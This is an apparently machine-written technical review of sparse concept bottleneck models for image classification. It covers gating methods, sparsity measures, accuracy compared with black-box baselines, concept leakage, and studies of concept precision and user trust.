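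The λ that gives the desired sparsity isn't known in advance, so elastic-net solvers fit a series of classifiers, called the regularization path. The path starts with a λ large enough to make every weight zero, then lowers it step by step until the classifier is dense. Older solvers update one weight at a time, and according to Wong and colleagues they scaled poorly to deep learning even for a single λ. Their own solver, GLM-SAGA, follows the same path but takes gradient steps that reuse earlier gradients to reduce noise. It fits the entire path for ImageNet in hours on one graphics processor. *Take 5* (2023), a paper on classifying images with a handful of features, explains that gradient steps can bring a weight very close to zero without reaching it, so the solver also sets any weight below a small threshold to exactly zero after each step.

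Researchers still have to choose a point on the path. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest classifier whose accuracy on validation data was within 5% of the best. Oikarinen and colleagues aimed for 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, which they judged few enough to interpret while keeping good accuracy. This is less than 1% of the 4,505 concepts in their ImageNet list, but 12% to 17% of the 211 in their CUB list.

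### Gates that open for one image at a time

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, objected that a fixed set of concepts per class is too rigid. A puffin seen from behind, for instance, shows different features from one seen head-on. They left W without any sparsity penalty and used a mask instead, with one gate per concept that is either open (1) or closed (0):

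class scores = W (z ⊙ s)

Here s holds the concept scores, which are CLIP's similarities between the image and each phrase, z holds the gates, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Each gate is a Bernoulli variable, in other words a biased coin. The probability πᵢ that gate i opens depends on the image through a second learned matrix G, which has one row gᵢ per concept:

πᵢ = sigmoid(gᵢ · φ(x))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5.

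Training learns G and W together by minimising the class loss plus β times a penalty for each gate. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the gate's chance of opening with a chance of 1 in 10,000. A gate with a 1% chance of opening incurs a penalty of 0.04, one with a 50% chance 3.9, and one with a 90% chance 8.0. Panousis and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so a single open gate adds almost nothing to the loss. But keeping all 4,505 gates of an ImageNet model at 90% would add about 3.6 for every image, which is large given that guessing at random among the 1,000 classes gives a class loss of 6.9. Gates therefore tend to stay closed unless their concepts help to predict the class.

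A coin toss creates a technical problem. Training works by asking how the loss would change if π were slightly higher, but the outcome of a toss jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no such slope. The standard remedy is to replace the toss during training with a smooth imitation, known as the Concrete relaxation:

z = sigmoid((gᵢ · φ(x) + log u − log(1 − u)) / t)

The number u is random between 0 and 1, and t is a temperature. If a gate has an even chance of opening and u is 0.6, then z is 0.6 at t = 1 and 0.98 at t = 0.1. At the lower temperature the gate is almost fully open, but z still changes smoothly with G.

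With a mid-sized CLIP backbone, an average of 7% of the concepts, or more than 300, were open for an ImageNet image. Panousis and colleagues show an example with about 217 open concepts and discuss the four that contribute most.

The relaxed gate above never reaches exactly 0. The Hard Concrete gate, which Louizos and colleagues devised in 2018 for removing weights from neural networks, fixes this by stretching the relaxed value and then cutting off the ends:

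z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 z′ − 0.1))

where z′ is the relaxed value from the previous formula. A z′ of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while a z′ of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. The penalty also changes. It is now the probability that the gate is not zero, summed over all concepts, so training pays directly for the expected number of open gates.

Panousis and Marcos compared these two designs with a simpler third one, in which the gate is the sigmoid value with an absolute-value penalty. In each design, they counted a concept as active if its gate exceeded a threshold, then refitted W using only the active concepts. The three designs had similar accuracy at the same sparsity, so the choice between them matters less than the strength of the penalty.

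The formula for π shows a weakness that all three share. The gate for "webbed feet" depends on the entire embedding through G, and only the class loss and the penalty train G, so nothing requires the gate to respond to webbed feet. Even if every concept score were fixed at 1 for every image, the model could still classify by the pattern of open and closed gates. Gates can also correct CLIP's errors in only one direction. As Panousis and colleagues acknowledge, a gate can switch off a concept that CLIP wrongly scored as high, but if CLIP gives zero to a concept plainly in the picture, opening the gate contributes nothing.

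### Concepts that compete

*Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) makes concepts compete with one another. Its model passes CLIP's similarities between an image and all m concepts through an extra m × m layer, then classifies from the output. The class loss trains only the final layer. A variant of CLIP's training loss trains the extra layer by raising the scores of matched pairs in a batch relative to mismatched ones.

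Sparsity is supposed to come from how this loss turns scores into probabilities. A program can draw one item from a list according to given probabilities by adding a particular kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, to the logarithm of each probability and taking the item with the largest total. Taking the largest has no useful slope, for the same reason that a coin toss has none. The Gumbel-Softmax replaces this step with a softmax, which divides the totals by a temperature and converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. Without the noise, three concepts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those shares at a temperature of 1. The leading concept's share rises to 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.999 at 0.1. Semenov and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it during training. Giving exactly one concept the entire share harmed accuracy.

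Any number of Bernoulli gates can be open at once, whereas in a softmax, raising the value of one concept lowers the others. However, the Gumbel-Softmax is applied only inside the training loss. The layer itself is an ordinary matrix, so its output is not guaranteed to contain zeros. The final layer is also dense, and Semenov and colleagues leave combining the Gumbel-Softmax with a sparse final layer to future work.

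Panousis and Marcos later trained this model, Sparse-CBM, on CUB, with the dataset's own attributes as concepts. They counted a concept as active if its contribution to the predicted class exceeded a threshold. With a low threshold, only 1% of the concepts were inactive and accuracy was 63.7%. Raising the threshold until 93% were inactive cut accuracy to 24.9%. In this test, the model used nearly all its concepts and depended on them, though Panousis and Marcos caution that such methods may not have been designed for a short list of human-defined attributes.

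### Sparse by one count, dense by another

A model can have sparse weights without being sparse per input, and vice versa. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the NEC, the average number of non-zero weights per class, to compare models fairly. They hold it fixed across models, for example at 5, because even random concepts give good accuracy when a class can use enough of them. Because the elastic net penalises W as a whole, one class may keep fifteen weights while another keeps two.

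Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, the later version of their work on concepts found in the backbone, count active concepts per input. A concept is active for an image if its score, after any gate, is not zero and at least one class gives it a non-zero weight. The difference shows up in an invented classifier with three classes and six concepts:

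| | Webbed feet | Flat bill | Red crown | Pointed bill | Striped wing | Upturned tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for duck | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for woodpecker | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights for wren | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Scores of one duck photograph | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each class uses two concepts, so the NEC is 2. The photograph gets 2.6 for duck, 0.7 for woodpecker and 0.3 for wren. All six concepts are active because none of the photograph's concept scores is zero and every concept has a nonzero weight for at least one class. If we replace every zero weight with 0.1 and add a gate that keeps only the two highest concept scores, the NEC rises to 6, the maximum, while the number of active concepts drops to 2.

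Most concepts can also be active in a full-size model with a low NEC. Schrodi and colleagues trained the model of Srivastava and colleagues on ImageNet with an NEC of 5 and found that 3,019 concepts (70%) were active for an average photograph. With 1,000 classes, an NEC of 5 means 5,000 non-zero weights, enough for most concepts to have a non-zero weight for at least one class. In the label-free model, 94% of the concepts were active.

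These counts exaggerate how much a person has to read. The duck's score depends on two concepts, and explaining why the photograph is classified as a duck and not a woodpecker takes four. Most of the 3,019 concepts on ImageNet presumably matter only to classes the model was never close to predicting. The NEC understates the reading required, because it leaves out the concepts of the closest competing class. Panousis and Marcos, who count only concepts that contribute noticeably to the predicted class, found about 4% of concepts active for a label-free model on CUB, while Schrodi and colleagues counted 99.95%. The two models used different concept lists, but a gap this wide comes mostly from what each group counted.

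### Gates on top of sparse weights

Schrodi and colleagues impose both kinds of sparsity. They train W with the elastic net, again with α = 0.99, and put a gate between the concept scores and W. Unlike the Bernoulli gates, theirs work on the concept scores themselves and never see the rest of the embedding. Each concept has a learned offset o, which must not be negative, and they tried three rules for a concept with score s:

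- **ReLU** outputs s − o if this is positive and 0 otherwise. With an offset of 0.25, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.05.
- **JumpReLU** outputs the full score s if it exceeds o and 0 otherwise, so the same score stays at 0.30.
- **TopK** subtracts the offsets and then keeps only the k largest results, as in a sparse autoencoder.

ReLU and JumpReLU need an extra penalty to make the gates close. ReLU uses an elastic net penalty on the gate's output. JumpReLU penalizes the number of open gates, which changes in jumps, so training has to use an approximate gradient. TopK needs no such penalty because k directly sets the number of active concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU are harder to tune because the strength of the weight penalty and other settings also affect how many concepts stay active.

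With TopK, an average of 42 of the 3,000 concepts (1.4%) were active per ImageNet photograph. On CUB the share was 32%, so the same design can be far less sparse on a dataset with a short concept list. Schrodi and colleagues also tried the Bernoulli gates of Panousis and colleagues on their own concepts and found 67% of the concepts active on ImageNet and 100% on CUB. Panousis and colleagues had reported 7% to 9% on ImageNet and 13% to 21% on CUB. The backbones and concepts were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but the prior of one in 10,000 evidently does not determine how many gates open.

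A tight limit on active concepts also seems to make it harder for random directions to reproduce a linear probe. When Schrodi and colleagues lowered this limit, k, accuracy dropped quickly with random concepts but much less with the concepts they had discovered.

Early versions of their model also relied too heavily on a single concept. In the 2024 version of the paper, Schrodi and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity of the weights. The published version reports the problem without giving a cause, but the explanation is plausible. If two concepts both indicate a duck and one is slightly more reliable, training with the absolute-value penalty is unlikely to spread the weight over both.

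Their remedy is concept dropout, which sets each concept that has passed the gate to zero with a fixed probability at each training step. The 2024 version used a probability of 0.2. A class that depends on one concept then loses its only evidence in 20% of the steps in which that concept appears, while a class that can use either of two concepts loses both in only 4%. Dropout therefore favors keeping the second concept, which counteracts the weight penalty. It sometimes raised accuracy as well, although Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between the dropout rate and accuracy across their datasets.

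## The case that readability costs little accuracy

Researchers who build sparse CBMs argue that, with good concepts and a strong backbone, a readable classifier need not be much less accurate than the black box it replaces. A fair test compares the CBM, at a stated sparsity, with a linear probe or a full network on the same backbone.

The argument goes back to Koh and colleagues, whose models were not sparse. On the knee x-rays, graded on a four-level scale, their best bottleneck models had a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the standard network. The task favoured bottleneck models because radiologists use the same ten concepts to decide the grade, so the list omitted little that mattered. The part of the model that turned concepts into a grade was a small neural network, which is harder to read than a table of weights.

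The bird results depended more on how the concept scores were trained. The bottleneck model that came within 2.4 points of the standard network was trained jointly on the concept labels and the bird species. When Koh and colleagues trained the scores only to match the human labels, the gap was more than 6 points. Most of that gap closed only when the scores could follow the labels less closely. The labels were still useful, because the lowest error, 16.2%, came from a standard network that learned to predict the concepts as a side task but did not use those predictions to classify the birds.

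### Accuracy at a stated sparsity

In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) compared several methods at an NEC of about 30. Their own model uses a second network to compute each concept's class weights from its text embedding, so users can change the list of concepts without retraining everything. With ViT-L/14, a large CLIP image encoder, the model was 0.8 points less accurate than the dense baseline on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 to 4.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes), CUB, ImageNet and Places365 (scenes).

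With a ResNet50, an older and weaker backbone, the average accuracy gap was 5.4 points instead of 3.3. This supports the claim that readability sacrifices less accuracy when the backbone is strong. The 2023 label-free model's gap on ImageNet also shrank with the better backbone, from 7.1 to 4.4 points. The newer method beat it there by less than a point with either backbone.

Du and colleagues describe their dense baseline as a linear layer on the concepts, so it may not be a true linear probe. This probably makes little difference to the ViT-L/14 results, because the linear-probe accuracies that Gong and colleagues list for the same encoder are within 0.7 points of that baseline on all four datasets the two papers share.

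De Santis and colleagues tested much shorter explanations by limiting the number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution to a class score is its own score multiplied by its weight. NCC is the average, over images and classes, of how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total, ignoring signs. For example, if six concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a class score, the largest four add up to 9.6 out of 10, so the count is 4, although the class has six non-zero weights. An NCC of 5 is therefore a looser limit than an NEC of 5, which counts every non-zero weight.

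At an NCC of 5, where about five concepts account for nearly all of a class score, the concept bottleneck model (CBM) was 3.0 points less accurate than the original network on CUB and 4.0 points less accurate on ImageNet. These results are some of the best evidence that readability reduces accuracy only slightly, because the two models share a backbone and the CBM relies on so few concepts. On ISIC 2018, a set of skin-lesion images in seven classes, the gap was 6.6 points. Averaged over six NCC levels from 5 to 30, the gap was 2.5 points on both CUB and ImageNet and 3.9 points on ISIC 2018.

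The object-detector method of Srivastava and colleagues appears to do even better. De Santis and colleagues found that it nearly matched the black box on CUB at an NCC of only 1.5, but it also did so with random words as concepts, because its labels depend on the class. When they changed the method to check every image for every concept, accuracy at an NCC of 5 was 69.1%, 7.6 points below the black box.

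*Concept Flow Models* (2026), which arranges its bottlenecks in a hierarchy, also uses random concepts as a control, and its results support the view that readability reduces accuracy only slightly. The model reaches 91.6% on CIFAR-10 at an NEC of 6.9, compared with 94.6% for a linear probe. With random concepts at the same NEC, accuracy falls to 76.5%. At an NEC of 57, the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues got 91.2%, while an ordinary CBM with random concepts got 89.2%. Good concepts thus added about 15 points when each class could use only about seven, but 2 points when it could use 57.

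*AnyBottle* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that its concept bottleneck model matches or exceeds its black-box teacher on all six datasets tested. On five of the six, a linear probe on the same sparse-autoencoder features used 16 to 60 times as many concepts as the bottleneck model. Matching the teacher means less on the skin-lesion dataset, where the teacher was weak.

### Matching the linear probe

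Two other models from 2026 match or beat a linear probe, but neither result shows that a few concepts are enough. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model called PS-CBM on 11 datasets with a CLIP ResNet50 backbone. PS-CBM merges concepts that score similarly across images and assigns each merged concept to all the classes it came from. Its average accuracy was 78.3%, which is 1.0 to 7.4 points higher than that of eight earlier CBMs. It used an average of 545 concepts per dataset, while the closest competitor in accuracy, the sparse-autoencoder model of Rao and colleagues, used 8,192. Only one of the eight used fewer concepts than PS-CBM, with 291 concepts and an accuracy of 71.8%.

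PS-CBM also beat the linear probe on every dataset, by about two points on average. This is surprising because a linear probe can represent any classifier that a linear CBM can, so the advantage must come from training. One likely source is the concept labels, which Zhao and colleagues produced with a different CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16. That encoder was more accurate than the ResNet50 on all five datasets where Panousis and colleagues compared the two. The labels can pass on some of what the better encoder detects, and the linear probe was trained without them. The labels also depend on the class, as in the original method of Srivastava and colleagues.

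Zhao and colleagues report the length of the concept list instead of the NEC. Their measure of efficiency divides accuracy by a term that grows with the list:

accuracy / (logₖ m)^0.25

Here m is the number of concepts and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell all the classes apart, which is 10 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With k = 10, raising m from 500 to 8,000 lowers the result by only about 9%. The measure also doesn't account for how many concepts a decision uses, so a class could draw on five of the 545 concepts or on all of them and get the same result.

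Gong and colleagues came within half a point of the linear probe, averaging 86.97% against 87.38% on 11 datasets with ViT-L/14. Their method relies on per-input sparsity rather than sparse class weights, but the search for the number of active concepts per image started at 650. The encoder's embedding has 768 numbers, so 650 independent concepts can reproduce most of it and should give nearly the same accuracy. In a separate test on three datasets, accuracy nearly stopped improving at around 300 concepts, which is still far too many for a person to read for each image.

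The table compares these results. The black-box column shows the result for a linear probe or full network on the same backbone, except for Du and colleagues, where it shows their dense baseline.

| Method | Year | Backbone | Dataset | Concepts used | Accuracy (%) | Black box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, joint training | 2020 | Inception-v3 | CUB | all 112 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
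| Panousis and colleagues | 2023 | CLIP ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | about 77 per image | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, modified | 2024 | ResNet18 | CUB | NCC 5 | 69.1 | 76.7 |
| Du and colleagues | 2025 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CUB | NEC about 28 | 80.5 | 85.2 |
| Du and colleagues | 2025 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | NEC about 28 | 80.6 | 84.1 |
| De Santis and colleagues | 2026 | ResNet18 | CUB | NCC 5 | 73.7 | 76.7 |
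| De Santis and colleagues | 2026 | ResNet50 | ImageNet | NCC 5 | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2026 | CLIP ResNet50 | CUB | | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Gong and colleagues | 2026 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CUB | 650 or more per image | 84.8 | 84.5 |

### How comparisons mislead

The figures in the accuracy column are not directly comparable, because the backbone and the sparsity both change from row to row. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues originally reported 74.6% for the label-free model on CUB, using a ResNet18 trained on birds and their usual 25 to 35 weights per class. De Santis and colleagues, also with a ResNet18, got 58.1% at an NCC of 5. Du and colleagues held the NEC just below 30 and got 56.9% with a ResNet50 and 75.4% with ViT-L/14. The choice of backbone or sparsity level can change a single method's accuracy by more than 15 points, which is more than the gain reported for most new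 methods.

A loose limit also hides differences between methods. At an NCC of 5, De Santis and colleagues' model was 15.6 points more accurate on CUB than the label-free model. Its average lead across NCC levels from 5 to 30 was 3.1 points.

A bottleneck can appear more accurate than a black box when the two use different backbones. The main table of Panousis and colleagues lists their gated model at 79.3% on ImageNet and a standard network at 76.1%, but the gated model uses CLIP's ViT-B/16 and the standard network is a ResNet50. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the table allows a comparison on the same backbone, the gated model is 2.3 and 2.5 points less accurate.

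Reported accuracies still differ somewhat when the backbone is the same. Zhao and colleagues report 58.6% accuracy on CUB for the label-free model with CLIP's ResNet50, while Gong and colleagues report 62.4%. Neither paper gives an NEC for these figures, so differences in sparsity or other aspects of training could explain the gap. A one-point lead, such as PS-CBM's over its closest competitor, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

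### Where a gap remains

Using readable concepts still lowers accuracy when classes differ only in small details. In the tests by Du and colleagues, CUB had the largest accuracy gap of the five datasets with either backbone, 7.5 points with ResNet50 and 4.7 with ViT-L/14. Two species that share almost every concept on the list are hard to distinguish by those concepts, even if the backbone's features separate them easily.

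Accuracy on fine-grained classes also depends on the exact list of concepts. Du and colleagues replaced all the concepts in their trained model with a list written by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, without further training. Accuracy with ViT-L/14 fell only from 97.2% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10, but from 80.5% to 23.1% on CUB. Rewording the concepts affects the recognition of a truck much less than the ability to tell one sparrow from another. Du and colleagues recommend caution with such lists for fine-grained or highly specialised datasets.

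Zhao and colleagues found that PS-CBM's accuracy rose sharply when they let each class keep one concept that no other class used, and levelled off after two. Shared concepts alone were evidently not enough. However, a concept used by only one class can be close to a renamed class label.

Very short lists are also a problem when members of a class look different from one another. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet puts in one class whether they are peeled or growing in a field. Each photograph may need only a few concepts, but the class as a whole needs more. An NEC of 5 doesn't allow for this, and it limits a three-class classifier to 15 concepts. This is why they count contributions instead of weights.

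Even where the gap is small, the accuracy may not come from the named features. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained networks only to predict concepts, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. Accuracy was 72% with a ResNet50 but 43% with a network limited to image patches about 33 pixels across. Some bird features are too large to fit in such a patch, but the scores may also have contained information about the species unrelated to the concepts they name.

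## The case that accuracy is gained from concepts that do not mean what they say

Critics of sparse CBMs accept that the classifiers are accurate but doubt that the named concepts are responsible. They suspect that much of the accuracy comes from leakage, which is class information in the concept scores beyond what the named concepts describe, and which cannot be detected from accuracy alone.

### How a score can contain the class

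Suppose a classifier has one concept, "striped wing", and three classes. Wrens and snipes have striped wings, and crows do not. The concept detector gives wrens a score s of about 0.9, snipes 0.7 and crows 0.1, perhaps because the wrens in its training images were closer to the camera. The class scores are 20s − 12 for wren, 10s − 4 for snipe and 0 for crow.

| Photograph | s | Wren | Snipe | Crow | Decision |
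|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 0 | wren (right) |
| Snipe | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | snipe (right) |
| Crow | 0.1 | −10 | −3 | 0 | crow (right) |
| The same snipe, after a person sets s to 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 0 | wren (wrong) |

The classifier predicts the right class in all of the first three rows. If a score above 0.5 counts as "present", the concept predictions are all correct too. But knowing that a bird has striped wings isn't enough to determine whether it is a wren or a snipe. The classifier separates them by the size of the score, which depends on something other than stripes. Sparsity doesn't prevent this, since the classifier does it with only two non-zero weights for three classes (an NEC of 0.67).

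In the last row, a person sees the snipe's stripes and confirms the concept. Although this correction is accurate, it changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong.

An intermediate score can occur without leakage. For example, a score may be 0.7 because leaves hide half the wing. Leakage occurs when the differences between scores follow the class instead of the visible evidence for the concept.

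### What training leaves open

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ran an early test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained models on the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used, each with only one of the ten concepts. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept. A model whose prediction depends only on the concept should be no more accurate than this comparison.

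The jointly trained models had root mean square errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, much lower than the 0.59 to 0.80 for predictions from the true values. For one concept, the error was 0.44 using the jointly trained model's score and 0.80 using the true value. The independently trained model also had an error of 0.44, but it used all ten concepts.

When the concept predictor learned only from the human labels, the one-concept models stayed much closer to the comparison. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. Koh and colleagues also used joint training to bring their bird model within 2.4 points of a standard network, so part of that accuracy may have come from leakage.

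They also drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs, even with independent training. This evidence is weaker because, as Margeloiu and colleagues note, saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept scores. In addition, the bird labels describe the species, so any part of the bird that identifies the species helps predict them.

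Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards each score for predicting its concept, but it doesn't penalise the score for containing anything else. In principle, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a third term to the loss:

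class loss + β × (sum of the concept losses) + γ × (sum of (score − target)²)

For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. For "striped wing", the target would pull the scores of both wrens and snipes towards +3, which shrinks the gap between their scores. The model also adds random noise to the scores, so small remaining differences are hard to use.

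To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known properties of the images from the list of concepts. They trained separate networks to predict these properties, first from the true concepts alone and then from the true concepts plus the model's scores. The table's leakage column gives the share of uncertainty about a withheld property that the scores removed.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary CBM (%) | Leakage, minimal CBM (%) | Accuracy, ordinary CBM (%) | Accuracy, minimal CBM (%) |
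|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |

The figures for the minimal CBM use the largest of three values of γ. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects whose properties are all known. The task is to name the object's shape. The concepts left on the list give little information about the shape, yet the ordinary CBM was almost always right, so most of its accuracy must have come from leakage.

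The results on photographs support the critics less. On CUB, the ordinary CBM leaked little about the withheld attributes, and the remedy lowered accuracy by 4 points. With the middle value of γ, leakage was 2.8% and accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary CBM's. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when images vary a lot.

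Concept accuracy would not have revealed any of this. On CUB it was 96.3% for the ordinary model and 95.8% for the minimal one, and on the two sets of simple objects every model predicted the listed concepts perfectly.

Havasi and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy in 2022, rounding each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before computing the class. In the example, wrens and snipes would then be indistinguishable. Almudévar and colleagues tested an extension of this method that also models dependencies between concepts, and its accuracy was 24.2% on MPI3D and 75.5% on CUB. Both remedies therefore reduce accuracy greatly when the concept list omits what the class depends on, and by a few points when it omits little.

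Information can also leak between concepts, for instance if the score for "grey wing" reveals the length of the bill. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) propose separate measures for leakage about the class and leakage about other concepts.

### Accurate classifiers with the wrong concepts

A more direct question for sparse classifiers is whether the few concepts in an explanation are present in the image. Panousis and Marcos measure this with concept precision, the share of concepts marked active for an image that are present in it. They use CUB and SUN because both datasets include human attribute labels for individual images. Their version of CUB has 312 attributes, and SUN has 102 attributes and 700 kinds of scene.

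They compared two ways of scoring the attributes from the same CLIP image embeddings. The first is a single linear layer trained on the human labels. The second uses no concept labels and scores each attribute by CLIP's similarity between the image and the attribute's name. They tested both with the three kinds of gate described earlier, which switch off most concepts for each image.

CLIP was very poor at recognising bird attributes. Panousis and Marcos report the AUC, which is the chance that a random image with an attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On CUB, CLIP's AUC was 0.54 with the ViT-B/16 encoder and 0.57 with the larger ViT-L/14, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 for the trained predictor. On SUN, CLIP reached about 0.74 and the predictor 0.95.

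If the classifiers depended on what the attributes mean, those using CLIP's scores should have been much worse at recognising birds. The table shows the results for CUB with ViT-L/14. Sparsity here is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image.

| Concept scores | Gate | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | absolute-value penalty | 68.8 | 0.974 | 0.175 | 0.37 |
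| CLIP | Hard Concrete | 83.2 | 0.837 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4 | 0.956 | 0.182 | 0.38 |
| Predictor | absolute-value penalty | 77.3 | 0.941 | 0.474 | 0.67 |
| Predictor | Hard Concrete | 80.0 | 0.843 | 0.339 | 0.56 |
| Predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5 | 0.966 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

The most accurate of the six classifiers uses CLIP's nearly random scores. This is possible because a score that measures stripes badly is still a fixed measurement of the embedding, and 312 such measurements can separate species regardless of what the measurements are called. The gates can also help separate species, because they depend on the whole embedding.

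That classifier marks about 51 of the 312 attributes as active for a typical photograph, and about 8 of those are actually present. This is not much better than choosing at random, since precision was still 0.106 when Panousis and Marcos set another model's threshold so low that nearly every attribute counted as active. The classifier in the last row marks about 11 attributes, and about 6 are correct. For one photograph of a cactus wren, the CLIP classifier marked 27 attributes and got 2 right, while the predictor-based one marked 12 and got 6 right.

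The last column combines the three measures into one, which they call Clarity. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy, sparsity and precision:

Clarity = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/sparsity + 1/precision)

For the most accurate classifier, this is

3 / (1/0.832 + 1/0.837 + 1/0.153) = 3 / (1.20 + 1.19 + 6.54) ≈ 0.336

which the paper lists as 0.33. For the classifier in the last row, it is

3 / (1/0.775 + 1/0.966 + 1/0.538) = 3 / (1.29 + 1.04 + 1.86) ≈ 0.72

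An ordinary average would give 0.61 and 0.76, making the two look fairly similar. In the harmonic mean, the low precision contributes 6.54 to a denominator of 8.93, so high accuracy cannot make up for it. Panousis and Marcos chose the formula for this reason, arguing that a model with the wrong concepts has failed as an explanation however well it does otherwise.

Clarity has a weakness as a measure of readability because it measures sparsity as a share of the concept list. A model with 95% of its concepts inactive gets the same credit for sparsity whether that leaves 16 concepts out of 312 or 150 out of 3,000. Precision is still informative by itself, whereas the usual alternative, binary accuracy (the share of all present-or-absent judgements that are right), is misleading. Most attributes are absent from most photographs, so a model can score well by marking nearly everything absent. Binary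 accuracy was 88.2% for the CLIP classifier in the first row and 90.2% for the predictor-based one in the last, although their precision was 0.175 and 0.538.

On SUN, precision was low even with the trained predictor. With ViT-L/14, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.35, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for CLIP's scores. But with all three gates, the classifier using CLIP's scores was 3 to 6 points more accurate than the classifier using the predictor's scores. Some of SUN's attributes, such as "stressful", are hard to check in a picture. CUB's labels have errors too, and some attributes are recorded as not visible, so a few of the concepts counted as wrong may be right. Labelling errors are very unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of score, because both were measured against the same labels.

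Human labels do not remove the problem entirely. Panousis and Marcos also trained a classifier on the predictor's scores without gates, using only attributes that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, accuracy was 81.1% and precision was 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy fell to 61.7% and precision rose to 0.65. Almost 20 points of accuracy therefore depended on attributes with scores below 0.5, which were probably absent according to the predictor. Some of this is legitimate evidence, since a red crown is more likely at a score of 0.3 than at 0.02, but an explanation that lists "red crown" because of a 0.3 score will usually be wrong.

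### What people trusted

Panousis and Marcos tested Clarity against the judgement of 50 people recruited online. Each participant saw 30 cases. Each case showed the concepts a model had marked active for a bird photograph and how strongly each concept counted for or against the predicted class. Participants used the concepts to rate whether the model had classified the photograph correctly, from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT"). A model's trust score is its average rating.

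Trust correlated very closely with Clarity (r = 0.97), but this figure was calculated from only eight models. The study used 100 photographs and 800 photograph-model pairs, but the correlation compares one average per model. The published p-values are consistent with a sample of eight. For example, sparsity had a correlation of 0.63 (p = 0.09).

The study has too few points to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone, which had a correlation of 0.94. The models also fall into two groups. Those based on the trained predictor averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those based on CLIP's scores averaged −0.03 and 0.25. A gap like this can produce most of a high correlation even if Clarity does not rank the models well within either group.

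The trust ratings measure how confident people were that a model was right, but Panousis and Marcos do not report how often people's judgements were correct. Trust was somewhat lower for the more accurate models (r = −0.47), though with eight models this could easily be chance. The study supports the modest conclusion that people are less willing to believe a classifier whose listed concepts do not fit.

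### Whether the explanations help anyone decide

A more demanding test is whether concepts improve the final decision, either because people correct them or because seeing them helps people judge better. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections on artificial data, where the rule connecting concepts to classes is known. The main task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by the shape or presence of body parts such as feet and knees. A standard network classified 88% of the pictures correctly.

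With the concepts from the true rule, a CBM classified 84.5% of the robots correctly by itself and 92.0% once every concept had its true value, which is how interventions are supposed to work. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the list with twelve concepts that annotators might write after seeing a limited sample of robots. The new list omitted four of the ten kinds of foot. Correcting every concept now raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the standard network, because corrections cannot supply concepts that are missing from the list.

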